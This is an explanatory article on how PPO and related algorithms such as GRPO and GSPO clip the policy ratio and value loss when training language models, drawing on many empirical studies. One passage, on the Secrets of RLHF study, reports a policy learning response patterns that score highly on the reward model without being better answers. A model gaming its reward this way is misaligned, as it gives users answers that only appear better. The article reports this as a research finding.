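# Clipping the policy ratio and the value loss in PPO for language models

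## How PPO trains a language model and where clipping enters

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. A system acts, a reward scores the outcome, and training makes well-scored actions more likely. A language model's actions are tokens, the words and word fragments it produces one after another. PPO takes several training steps on the same batch of sampled text, and it clips the loss to keep those steps from changing the model too much. Once a token's probability has moved past a set limit relative to the model that produced the text, moving it further in the favored direction no longer improves the loss.

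Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) first tested PPO on simulated robots and 49 Atari games, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied an existing implementation called PPO2 to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They chose the batch size, the learning rate and a few other settings for the new task and left the rest, including the clip range, at their defaults. The 2017 paper had suggested a clip range of 0.2, first tested on the simulated robots, and that value is still common for language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it for InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) used it for models of 70 to 410 million parameters.

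### One round of training

Each training round starts with a set of prompts. The policy, which is the language model being trained, writes a response to each prompt by sampling one token at a time from its probability distribution over possible next tokens. In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt is the starting state, each token is an action, and each later state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, note that this environment is unusually simple because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text.

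The responses sampled for one round form the rollout batch. Ouyang and colleagues used 512 responses per batch and 256,000 in all, or 500 rounds. During sampling, the program also records, for every token, the log-probability that the policy gave it and a prediction from a second network, the value model. Both kinds of clipping later compare a newly computed number with the corresponding recorded one.

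Each response then receives a reward, commonly in one of two settings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt (Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers rank between four and nine at a time), and a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The reward model then scores the new responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer instead. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a typical rule for mathematics, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise.

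The score applies to the whole response, so it doesn't show which of its several hundred tokens earned it. PPO uses the value model, also called the critic, to divide the credit among the tokens. The value model predicts the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, from the prompt and a partial response. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) initializes the value model as a copy of the reward model. This is sensible because both networks estimate quality from text, although the value model has to evaluate unfinished responses rather than finished ones.

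The advantage of a token is how much better the outcome was than the value model predicted before that token. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the policy has written "The capital is". The value model predicts a return of 0.4. The policy then samples "Canberra", the prediction rises to 0.9, and the finished response earns the reward. The advantage of "Canberra" is 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5 if estimated from the next prediction, or 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 if estimated from the return that followed. Both estimates would have been negative if the policy had written "Sydney". Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) blends these two kinds of estimate, with a parameter λ that sets how much to rely on the value model's later predictions and how much on the actual rewards.

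Training pushes the probability of a token in its context up if the token's advantage is positive and down if it is negative. At the same time, it minimizes the value model's loss, which is the squared difference between the model's prediction and an estimate of the return computed from the batch.

### Why the policy drifts within a round

Sampling and scoring long responses takes a lot of compute, so PPO makes several updates from each batch. It can split the batch into minibatches and take one optimizer step on each, or go through the whole batch more than once, and it often does both. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human feedback for research, does both, while Ziegler and colleagues only repeated the batch and Ouyang and colleagues only split it.

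| Work | Rollout batch | Minibatches | Passes | Optimizer steps per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues, Atari | 1,024 game steps | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summarization | 512 responses | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 512 responses | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| *AlpacaFarm* | 512 responses | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives one to four steps per batch as common practice.

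Every one of those steps changes the policy, but the text in the batch stays as it was. From the second step on, then, the model in training is no longer quite the model that wrote the responses. PPO keeps track of the gap with the probability ratio r, which divides the probability that the current policy gives a sampled token by the probability that the old policy gave it. The old policy is the frozen copy that generated the batch. Programs usually work with logarithms, so they subtract and then exponentiate, as in the PPO code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

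r = exp(log-probability under the current policy − log-probability under the old policy)

Suppose the old policy gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.20, with a natural logarithm of −1.609, and after a few steps the current policy gives it 0.25, with a logarithm of −1.386. The difference is 0.223, so the ratio is exp(0.223), or 1.25, which means the token has become 25% more likely. A ratio of 1 would mean no change, and 0.5 would mean the token had become half as likely.

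The ratio also multiplies the advantage in the loss. This is importance sampling, a standard correction for learning about one distribution from samples of another. Tokens count for more if the current policy gives them a higher probability than the old one did. The correction gets noisier as the ratio moves further from 1. Another problem is that the advantages describe how good a token was given what the old policy would have written next, and PPO does not recompute them as the policy changes. Schulman and colleagues warn that repeated steps on an ordinary policy-gradient loss, with the same data and no limit, often lead to "destructively large policy updates", and they propose clipping to address this.

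At the first step of a round, the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and nothing is clipped. A training run that took exactly one step per batch would therefore never clip a token, whatever its clip range, as long as the stored log-probabilities matched the model's own. The policy can still drift during a single pass over the data if that pass takes several steps. Ouyang and colleagues used each response only once, but by the eighth minibatch the policy had been updated seven times since the responses were generated.

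The log-probabilities may not match even when the weights are the same, because dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, changes the probabilities from one pass to the next. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, disable dropout because it makes the ratios differ from 1 already during the first pass. Old data have a larger effect. According to *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026), most ratios in a fresh batch are near 1 and the clip rarely acts, but in a stale batch or one from a different policy, many tokens have ratios far from 1, and the clip range determines how much of the batch still contributes to the update.

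### The two clips and their lookalikes

PPO clips the policy ratio, usually with a setting of 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token's ratio leaves that range in the direction its advantage favors, the token contributes nothing to the policy's gradient. For example, "Canberra" has a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.25, so it contributes nothing. Some implementations also clip the value loss, which applies a comparable limit to the value model, measured from its prediction when the batch was collected.

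Three other techniques resemble PPO's clipping in name or purpose. Gradient-norm clipping shrinks the entire gradient of an optimizer step when its length exceeds a threshold, regardless of any individual token's ratio. Reward clipping caps the score before it is used to compute advantages. The KL penalty penalizes the policy for departing from a reference model, usually the one from which reinforcement learning began. It measures that departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

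The KL penalty is the easiest of these to confuse with the policy clip, because both limit how far the same network moves. The penalty compares the policy with a reference model that typically stays fixed for the whole run, while the clip compares it with the old policy, which is reset to the current one at the start of every round. A policy can therefore stay within its clip range in each of 500 rounds and still finish far from where it started. According to Lambert, many RLVR recipes turn off the KL penalty. The loss then has no term that penalizes distance from the starting point.

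### GRPO: the same policy clip without a value model

Much recent work on clipping uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a model on mathematics with less computation. GRPO saves computation by dropping the value model, which usually has to be about as large as the policy. Shen and colleagues estimate that the value model roughly doubles the memory and compute requirements of training, and they add that it becomes unstable when rewards are sparse or all-or-nothing, as they usually are in RLVR.

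GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt. The advantage of each response is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in a group of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, including the correct early steps of a solution that goes wrong in its last line.

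GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and policy clip unchanged. Experiments with GRPO can therefore provide evidence about the policy clip, but applying their results to PPO requires some care, because in PPO neighboring tokens may have advantages of different sizes and even opposite signs. GRPO has no value model, so these experiments can't provide evidence about value-loss clipping.

### Entropy

The ratio follows one sampled token. Entropy describes the whole distribution from which the policy drew it, and it is high when many tokens have a real chance and low when one token takes nearly all the probability. Measured in bits, it is the sum over all possible tokens of −p log₂ p, where p is a token's probability. Take a policy that has only two tokens to choose from. At 50% each the entropy is 1 bit, the most that two options allow. At 90% and 10% it is 0.47 bits, and at 99% and 1% it is down to 0.08.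 (Training code often uses natural logarithms instead, so that the same even split comes out as 0.69.)

Entropy should fall somewhat when training works, because a model that has learned the answer should put more probability on it. Entropy collapse is a rapid decline in which the distribution narrows to near-certainty while the policy still has much to learn. The policy then keeps sampling nearly the same response, and it cannot raise the probability of a better one that it never samples. Under GRPO, if all four answers in a group are the same wrong answer, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy gets no signal from that prompt about which answer to prefer.

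## What the clipped policy loss does to a single token

For every sampled token, PPO computes the quantity below, and training tries to make its average over the batch as large as possible.

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)·A )

Here r is the token's probability ratio and A is its advantage. The clip function returns r if r lies between the two bounds, and otherwise returns the nearer bound. With both ε values at 0.2, it turns 1.3 into 1.2 and 0.7 into 0.8, and leaves 1.1 unchanged. Schulman and colleagues wrote the rule with a single ε for both sides. Optimizers usually minimize, so training code reverses the sign and minimizes the larger of −r·A and −clip(r)·A, which is equivalent to maximizing the smaller of r·A and clip(r)·A.

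The unclipped product r·A is the policy-gradient objective with the importance-sampling correction. Its gradient is r·A times the gradient of the token's log-probability. The clipped product has the same gradient inside the range, but outside the range it equals a bound times A, which is constant, so its gradient is zero. Whether a token outside the range contributes a gradient therefore depends on which product is smaller, which in turn depends on the sign of A.

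| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − ε_low | Gradient raises the probability | Gradient is zero |
| Within the range | Gradient raises the probability | Gradient lowers the probability |
| Above 1 + ε_high | Gradient is zero | Gradient lowers the probability |

The gradient vanishes in two of the six cells. In both, the ratio has already left the range in the direction that the advantage favors. The four out-of-range cells look like this with ε = 0.2:

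| A | r | r·A | clip(r)·A | Smaller of the two | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2, clipped | Zero |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7, unclipped | Pushes the probability up |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8, clipped | Zero |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3, unclipped | Pushes the probability down |

A good token at 1.3 has become 30% more likely, and raising its ratio to 1.4 would leave the objective at 1.2, so its gradient is zero. The bad token at 0.7 also has zero gradient, because the objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values, and −0.8 is smaller than −0.7. The other two gradients differ in strength because r multiplies them. The good token at 0.7 gets a weaker gradient than it would at 1, while the bad token at 1.3 gets a stronger one that keeps growing with the ratio. This is the only case where the rule leaves the gradient unlimited,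 and dual clipping addresses it.

Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, connect the same rule with the hinge loss, which is a standard loss for training classifiers. The sign of the advantage acts as a label that says on which side of 1 the ratio belongs, and ε is the margin by which the ratio has to clear 1:

|A| · max( 0, ε − sign(A)·(r − 1) )

For the four rows above, this loss is 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Its gradient is the negative of the clipped objective's gradient, so minimizing the loss is equivalent to maximizing the objective. When a classifier is trained with this kind of loss, examples it already classifies correctly by a large enough margin give no gradient. Similarly, the clipped loss in PPO gives no gradient for tokens whose ratio has already moved past the clipping threshold in the direction the advantage favors.

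Clipping acts on each token separately. Under GRPO, every token in a response has the same advantage, but the ratios differ, so an update may drop some tokens and keep adjacent ones. Lambert describes this as fragmenting the learning signal across a single response.

### What the minimum adds to plain clipping

Without the minimum, the objective would be just clip(r)·A. The good token at a ratio of 0.7 would then have a constant objective of 0.8 and no gradient. Its probability would have fallen by 30% when training should have raised it, and the token's own gradient could not reverse the drop.

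A token's probability can move in the wrong direction because all tokens share the same weights. For example, an update that raises the probability of "Sydney" after a prompt about Australia's largest city can also raise it after "The capital is", which lowers the probability of "Canberra" there even though its advantage is positive. If the ratio r for "Canberra" falls below the clipping range, the minimum selects the unclipped product r·A, so the token still has a gradient that can raise its probability. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes PPO as ignoring updates that would improve the objective too much through extreme ratios, but still applying updates that would lower it.

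*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) tested PPO without the minimum on simulated robots. This variant failed on every task, which suggests that PPO needs the minimum to work. Far fewer actions ended up outside the range on the wrong side when the minimum was included.

People call the clipped objective "pessimistic" because it takes the minimum of two terms, one of which is r·A, so it can never exceed r·A. But r·A is a surrogate, meaning an estimate computed from old data, so this is not a lower bound on the reward that the new policy will earn. The theory behind PPO does provide a lower bound on that reward, but only if the objective also subtracts a KL term. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) points out that many implementations omit the KL term, which removes the guarantee of improvement.

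### When each batch gets only one step

At the first step on a fresh batch, every ratio is normally 1, so every token is in the middle row of the case table. The clipped objective has the same value and gradient there as r·A. Since r is 1, that gradient is A times the gradient of the log-probability, which is the ordinary policy gradient.

In a run with one step per batch, the ratio always equals 1 when the gradient is computed, so an implementation can omit the clip and the minimum without changing any update. It can't replace the ratio with the number 1, because the loss would then be −A, a constant with zero gradient. The code has to differentiate either the log-probability or the ratio, which still depends on the weights even when it equals 1.

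The clip depends on the ratio before a step and doesn't limit the step itself. A high enough learning rate could raise a token's ratio from 1 to 2 in the first step. If the batch is used for a second step, the clip will stop that token's loss from pushing the ratio higher. If it isn't, the updated policy becomes the next old policy, the ratio starts again from 1, and the clip never acts on the jump. So with one step per batch, the size of an update depends on the learning rate and other controls such as gradient-norm clipping.

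In practice, the ratios often don't start at exactly 1. Lambert explains that large training systems generate text with one piece of software and train with another, and that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with the same weights, because they differ in numerical precision and in how they split up the work. If the old log-probabilities come from the generating software, the ratios start away from 1 and the clip can act on the very first step. Careful implementations recompute them with the training software, which brings the ratios back to 1. Asynchronous training also keeps generating text while the weights change. If the old policy is the slightly outdated copy that wrote a response, the ratios again start away from 1, and the clip can act even with one step per batch.

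### Why the ratio can leave the range anyway

A zero gradient means that a token contributes nothing to the next step. The step can still change the token's probability. Wang and colleagues, by their own account the first to explain why PPO fails to bound the ratio, state the condition exactly. Take a token that the clip has cut off, with advantage A, and write L for the clipped objective over the whole batch. If

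⟨∇L, ∇r⟩ · A > 0

then any sufficiently small step along ∇L moves the token's ratio further out of range. The angle brackets are an inner product, which is positive when two directions agree at least partly. In words, if the rest of the batch pulls the weights in a direction that also happens to raise a good token (or lower a bad one), the token goes along with it.

In a language model, a clipped token's probability can often keep rising because of updates from other tokens. Suppose "Canberra" has a positive advantage in two responses, after slightly different sentences. In the first, its ratio has reached 1.25 and it no longer contributes to the gradient. In the second, its ratio is 1.1, so it still does. Because similar contexts use similar weights, the step that raises the second "Canberra" is likely to raise the first one too.

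Optimizer momentum has a similar effect. Optimizers such as Adam base each step on a running average of recent gradients. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, a common choice, a gradient still has 59% of its initial weight five steps later. A token's earlier gradients therefore keep affecting its ratio after it leaves the clipping range. Separately, a token whose ratio is 1.19 still contributes its full gradient, so a single step may move the ratio well past 1.2.

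Across a million samples, Wang and colleagues found that the condition above held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. With an upper limit of 1.2, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on all the robot tasks, and on three of them more than 30% of the ratios were out of range at the end of a round. Although the theorem doesn't depend on the kind of task, the percentages surely do, and I don't expect those from a simulated walking robot to carry over to a language model with a much smaller learning rate.

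To keep the ratio in range, the objective would have to push it back once it crosses the boundary. Wang and colleagues did this with a method called rollback, which reverses the slope of the objective beyond the boundary. With their usual reversal strength of 0.3, a token with an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.3 scores 1.17, compared with 1.2 under PPO, and its score rises as the ratio returns towards 1.2. Rollback left far fewer ratios out of range and improved results on four of six robot tasks, but it made little difference on Atari games.

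The ordinary clip is still useful. When the same team widened the range to ε = 0.6 or removed the clip, the largest ratios grew much further and training failed on every robot task. Schulman and colleagues had found something similar on seven such tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a penalty, although the second average is negative only because of one task. Ilyas and colleagues had argued in 2018 that PPO's performance depends more on its other optimization tricks than on the clip, because a version with only the clip failed. These findings are compatible, since PPO seems to need both the clip and the other tricks on these tasks.

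### Whether the clip range is a trust region

Descriptions of PPO often call the clip range a "trust region". Reinforcement learning took the term from numerical optimization with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor. TRPO maximizes the average of r·A while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies within a fixed limit, where the old data are supposed to remain reliable. *RLHF* (2025), a survey, describes PPO's clip function as constraining the ratio to the trust region. Lambert uses the term more narrowly, for the area in which PPO applies the full policy gradient. That is an accurate name for the interval, but clipping does not guarantee that the policy stays inside it.

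The objection is that PPO has no such constraint. Ratios leave the range, as described above, and even a ratio that stayed inside would do little to limit changes in the rest of the distribution. Suppose the old policy gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.2, "Sydney" 0.5 and "Melbourne" 0.3, and then sampled "Canberra". The new policy gives them 0.2, 0.799 and 0.001. The ratio of the sampled token is 1, but the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is about 1.48 (in natural logarithms), and it grows without limit as the probability of "Melbourne" approaches zero. For comparison, one PPO update to the policy of a simulated hopping robot in the 2017 paper produced a divergence of about 0.02. Wang and colleagues prove the general result for any choice among three or more actions.

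Keeping the ratio of every possible token in range would limit the divergence, as *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) notes, but the clip applies only to the token the policy sampled. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) gives a looser condition: keeping the ratios between 0.5 and 2 effectively enforces a trust region based on total variation, another measure of distance between distributions. Ratios above 4 fail this condition too.

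Defenders of PPO usually reply that it was only meant as an approximation that needs less compute. TRPO needs second-order information about how the divergence curves as the weights change, which takes a lot of compute for a large network, while PPO needs only ordinary gradients. Schulman and colleagues correctly claimed that clipping removes the incentive to leave the range, and *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes its aim in much the same way.

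Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, show that a KL term with a separate coefficient for each sample reproduces the clipped gradient exactly. The coefficient is zero where clipping leaves the gradient unchanged and −r·A where clipping removes it. On five robot tasks, the clipped loss and the KL version produced indistinguishable training curves. This gives only limited support to the trust-region reading, because the coefficient is negative for clipped tokens with positive advantage, unlike in an ordinary KL penalty, and the term cancels the token's gradient without pulling the ratio back.

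The approximation does better on the robot tasks than the theory suggests. Wang and colleagues found that TRPO earned more reward than PPO on three of six tasks and less on the other three, including a simulated running cheetah, where TRPO earned 1,840 and PPO earned 4,600. Wang and colleagues' own method, which clips according to the KL divergence and pushes the policy back once it passes the limit, beat PPO on five of the six. Better enforcement therefore helped on these tasks, but a formal constraint alone did not guarantee a better policy.

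## How wide the clip range should be, and when it matters

The default clip range of 0.2 comes from a small comparison on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds per task. Schulman and colleagues got an average score of 0.82 with ε = 0.2, compared with 0.76 for 0.1 and 0.70 for 0.3. All three did far better than the version without a clip. In the same paper, they started the range at 0.1 for Atari games and shrank it linearly to zero over the run. Language-model researchers largely inherited the default of 0.2.

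The effect of ε depends on how often ratios reach the clip bounds. If every ratio in a run stays between 0.8 and 1.2, then ε = 0.2, ε = 0.3 and no clipping all produce the same updates.

### Evidence from simulated robots

The largest study of PPO's settings is also on robots. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents in five simulated environments and varied over 50 design choices. A value of ε that works with one learning rate may fail with another, so they grouped the choices that were likely to interact. Each experiment drew every setting in one group at random and left the others close to standard PPO. The group with ε also included the type of policy loss, the learning rate and the number of passes over each batch.

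The team trained each combination of settings with three seeds and took the median score. The score averages performance over the whole run, so it favors agents that learn quickly. For each value of a setting, they took the 95th percentile of the scores from all combinations that included that value. This is roughly the best score someone could expect from trying 20 random combinations of the other settings.

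Andrychowicz and colleagues found that ε values of 0.2 and 0.3 performed reasonably well in all five of their robot environments, but 0.1 or 0.5 did better in some. The best ε therefore depended on the task, even among robots with similar physics. They recommend starting at 0.25 and trying lower and higher values where possible.

The same experiment compared PPO's loss with several alternatives. PPO did best in four environments and was among the best in the fifth. The plain policy gradient, which has neither a ratio nor a clip, did worse in all five, probably because it can't handle data that become outdated during a round. The team concluded that keeping the new policy close to the one that collected the data is crucial for learning from few samples.

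Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. They asked how much of PPO's success comes from the clip and how much from other techniques in its standard code, such as reward scaling and a falling learning rate. They trained at least 80 agents for each estimate below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version of PPO | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
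|---|---|---|---|
| Clip and added techniques | 3,292 [3,157–3,426] | 2,513 [2,391–2,632] | 806 [785–827] |
| Clip only | 2,735 [2,602–2,866] | 2,142 [2,008–2,279] | 674 [656–695] |
| Added techniques only | 2,867 [2,701–3,024] | 2,371 [2,316–2,424] | 831 [798–869] |

The version without a clip had a higher average than the clip-only version on every task. It also came close to full PPO on the hopper and the humanoid, where the intervals overlap. But on the walker, full PPO earned about 15% more and the intervals don't overlap, so even this table doesn't fully support the claim that clipping is unnecessary.

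The clip was also not the only setting that differed. Engstrom and colleagues tuned each version separately, and their tuning gave the version without a clip much lower learning rates for the policy. On the walker, the rate was 0.0000725, compared with 0.0004 for full PPO. Across the three tasks, it was 5 to 7.5 times lower. They also tuned the added techniques, including the threshold for gradient-norm clipping. The table therefore compares two separately tuned algorithms. Schulman and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had tested training without the clip on similar tasks, and it largely failed.

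A lower learning rate can apparently achieve much of the clip's effect, which makes sense because both limit how far the policy moves in a round. But it also slows learning, which may be part of why the two 2020 studies seem to reach such different conclusions. Andrychowicz and colleagues scored agents on the whole run, while Engstrom and colleagues looked at the final reward. Removing the clip also can't beat PPO tuned over a wide enough range of ε, because the version without a clip was just PPO with ε set to 10³².

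### Language models that change slowly

RLHF starts from a model that already writes sensible text, whereas a robot policy usually starts from random weights. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that this better starting point makes much of PPO's protection unnecessary. After the first token of a response, their fine-tuned Llama model put about 60% of the probability on the most likely next token and over 90% on the top 16. They expected such a policy to produce few destructively large updates.

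To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue, with and without clipping. The reward curves barely differed, and if anything, removing the clip improved results slightly. Across all their models and datasets, which included a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and a summarization task, clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average.

Ahmadian and colleagues switched off value-loss clipping in the same runs, so they tested removing both clips together. Harm from removing one could have hidden a benefit from removing the other, although the similar curves make a large effect of either kind unlikely. The reward also still included a KL penalty, which discouraged the unclipped policy from moving far from its starting point.

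Their training setup explains much of the result. They took two optimizer steps per batch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Clipping can only take effect at the second step, when the policy has made just one small update. If the 5% figure averages over both steps, the share at the second step could be almost twice as high, but it would still be small. These experiments are good evidence that RLHF can do without the clip under these conditions, but they provide little evidence about training with eight steps per batch or a learning rate ten times higher.

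The same paper reports that a plain policy gradient beat PPO, with a win rate of 52.3% against 32.0% for the Llama model on dialogue. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of the clip, because the simpler method also drops the ratio and computes advantages from full returns, which helped in the paper's own tests.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) describe a different problem that appears in longer PPO runs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese dialogue model on batches of 128 responses, split into minibatches of 32, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. With an ordinary version of PPO, the policy eventually found response patterns that scored highly on the reward model but weren't better answers. The reward kept rising and the training loss looked normal. The signs of the problem were longer responses, a growing KL divergence from the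 initial model, and falling perplexity, which meant the policy had become more certain of its own text.

They compared three remedies: a KL penalty, an entropy bonus (which rewards the policy for keeping its distribution spread out), and a change to the importance-sampling correction so that it used the reference model. Training converged with all three, but it stayed stable for long only with the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. The team recommends the KL penalty because a 10% change in one of the entropy bonus's thresholds made training fail.

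Zheng, Dou and colleagues tested the ratio clip separately and listed it among the less important techniques. Changing the clip value had little effect on the results, and clipping did not stabilize training the way the KL penalty did.

This is expected, because the limit resets every round. Suppose a favorite opening phrase begins with a token whose probability is 0.001, and training raises this probability by 10% per round. The ratio never exceeds 1.1, so the clip never acts. Yet after 49 rounds the probability has passed 0.1, more than a hundred times its original value. A narrower clip range might at best slow this process.

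### When 0.2 does not prevent collapse

The experiments above used low learning rates. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, used larger updates to learn from fewer responses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with GRPO. Compared with a standard setup, they raised the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and cut the batch from 1,152 responses to 96. With eight responses per prompt, each update used only 12 prompts.

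Accuracy rose faster at first, then collapsed to well below the original model's. The same happened with two related algorithms. These runs used each batch for a single update, so clipping could not help.

Melo and colleagues therefore ran a separate test, reusing each batch two or five times. A clip range of 0.2 did not prevent collapse in either case. Narrower ranges made training more stable but lowered accuracy, and this trade-off was worse with five uses than with two. They suspect that heavy clipping biases the gradient because it removes the tokens whose probabilities have moved furthest in the direction the update favors and keeps all the others, so the remaining update no longer represents the whole batch.

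The KL penalty showed a similar trade-off. Only a strong penalty, with a coefficient of 1.0, helped prevent catastrophic updates, and it also reduced accuracy. In *Secrets of RLHF*, a coefficient of 0.05 was enough for long, stable runs. The two setups differ in too many ways to compare directly, including the algorithm, the task, where the penalty enters the calculation, and the learning rate, which was 30 times higher in the aggressive mathematics runs.

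The paper's remedy, CAPO, leaves out some tokens before the update. It uses the model's last layer to estimate how much a step based on each token would change the policy and the objective, and excludes tokens whose estimated effect is too large. It excluded at most about 8% of the tokens, and less than 2% after the early stages. With CAPO, training stayed stable under the aggressive settings and needed about one-thirtieth as many responses as standard GRPO to reach the same accuracy on the training task's benchmark.

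CAPO's success suggests why a better ε might not have been enough. CAPO estimates how far the next step will move the policy, and no value of ε limits that distance. The evidence comes from 100-step runs on one 7-billion-parameter model, by researchers testing their own method. It shows that an ε of 0.2 can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary training.

Some support comes from a larger model. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that GRPO training can collapse irreversibly. In their experience, returning to an earlier checkpoint and carefully retuning the clip range did not rescue such a run.

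### What decides whether the clip acts

The number of optimizer steps per batch matters because the ratio moves away from 1 only as updates accumulate. The table shows how much a token's probability would have to grow with each update for its ratio to reach 1.2 by the last step of a round.

| Steps per batch | Updates before the last step | Growth per update needed to reach 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The ratio stays at 1 |
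| 2 | 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 3 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 4.7% |
| 8 | 7 | 2.6% |
| 12 | 11 | 1.7% |

Each growth figure is a root of 1.2, such as 1.2^(1/7) = 1.026 for eight steps. In the two-step setup of Ahmadian and colleagues, a token had to become 20% more likely in one update to reach the upper bound. With InstructGPT's eight steps, seven updates of 2.6% each would be enough. Real token probabilities don't grow at a steady rate, and updates in different directions partly cancel, so these figures are the minimum steady growth needed to reach the bound, not predictions.

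The effect of a given ε also depends on whether those steps come from repeating the whole batch or from splitting it into minibatches. If the program repeats the whole batch, every token contributes to the first update, and a token with a positive advantage can keep raising its own ratio until it reaches the clip limit. If the program splits the batch and goes through it once, each token has only one chance to contribute, and updates on other tokens may move its ratio before then. For example, a token with a positive advantage in the eighth minibatch may already have a ratio of 1.25 because of the first seven updates. If that exceeds 1 + ε, the clip removes the token's only contribution.

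For small steps, the change in a token's log-probability is roughly proportional to the learning rate. If a token's ratio would reach 1.04 at one learning rate, it would reach about 1.04⁵, or 1.22, at a rate five times as high, which is outside the clip range when ε is 0.2. Doubling the learning rate without changing ε therefore makes the clip act more often. Learning rates aren't comparable between networks of very different sizes, however. The robot policies of Engstrom and colleagues had two layers of 64 units and used rates hundreds of times higher than those in RLHF, but their action probabilities didn't necessarily move hundreds of times faster.

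Using older data has the same effect as taking extra steps. If a copy of the model from four updates ago generated the response and supplies the denominator of the ratio, four updates may have already changed the token's probability before the first gradient is computed. The fourth row of the table would then apply to the first step.

Mixture-of-experts models add another source of movement in the ratio. They send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, called experts, and a small weight change can alter which ones it uses. In a 48-layer Qwen model, Zheng, Liu and colleagues found that about 10% of the experts active for the same response changed after each update. Token ratios then fluctuated sharply, because the current and old policies were partly using different subnetworks. The team had earlier dealt with this by recording the old policy's choice of experts and forcing the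 current policy to use the same ones when computing the ratio. GRPO converged normally on that model only with this fix. A wider clip range would have let more of the distorted ratios through, and a narrower one would have discarded tokens for reasons unrelated to learning.

### Why GSPO needs a range near 10⁻⁴

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), the algorithm that Zheng, Liu and colleagues introduced, replaces the separate token ratios with a single ratio for the whole response. Because the reward applies to the whole response, they argue that the ratio and the clip should as well. For a response y of T tokens, the ratio is

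s = ( π(y) / π_old(y) )^(1/T) = exp( (log r₁ + … + log r_T) / T )

where π(y) is the probability that the current policy gives the entire response after its prompt, and π_old(y) is the same for the old policy. The expression on the right shows that s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO uses it in the familiar clipped objective and computes advantages as GRPO does. If the clip acts, the whole response drops out of the gradient.

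"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" (GSPO) used an ε_low of 0.0003 and an ε_high of 0.0004 in its experiments. Its GRPO baseline used 0.2 and 0.27, which are several hundred times larger. The paper attributes the difference to how the two methods define the ratio. GSPO averages the log-ratio over all the tokens in a response, so its ratio usually stays much closer to 1 than GRPO's per-token ratios.

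Take a response that the policy has not yet trained on, and suppose that earlier updates have shifted the log-probability of each token by about σ. Some tokens have become more likely and others less likely, so most of these shifts cancel in the average. What remains is on the order of

σ / √T

If token probabilities change by about 1% each (σ = 0.01) and T = 1,000, this comes to 0.01 / √1,000, or about 0.0003. The average is also slightly below zero, because tokens sampled from the old policy are, on average, a little less likely under any other policy. For small changes, this offset is about σ²/2, or 0.00005 here.

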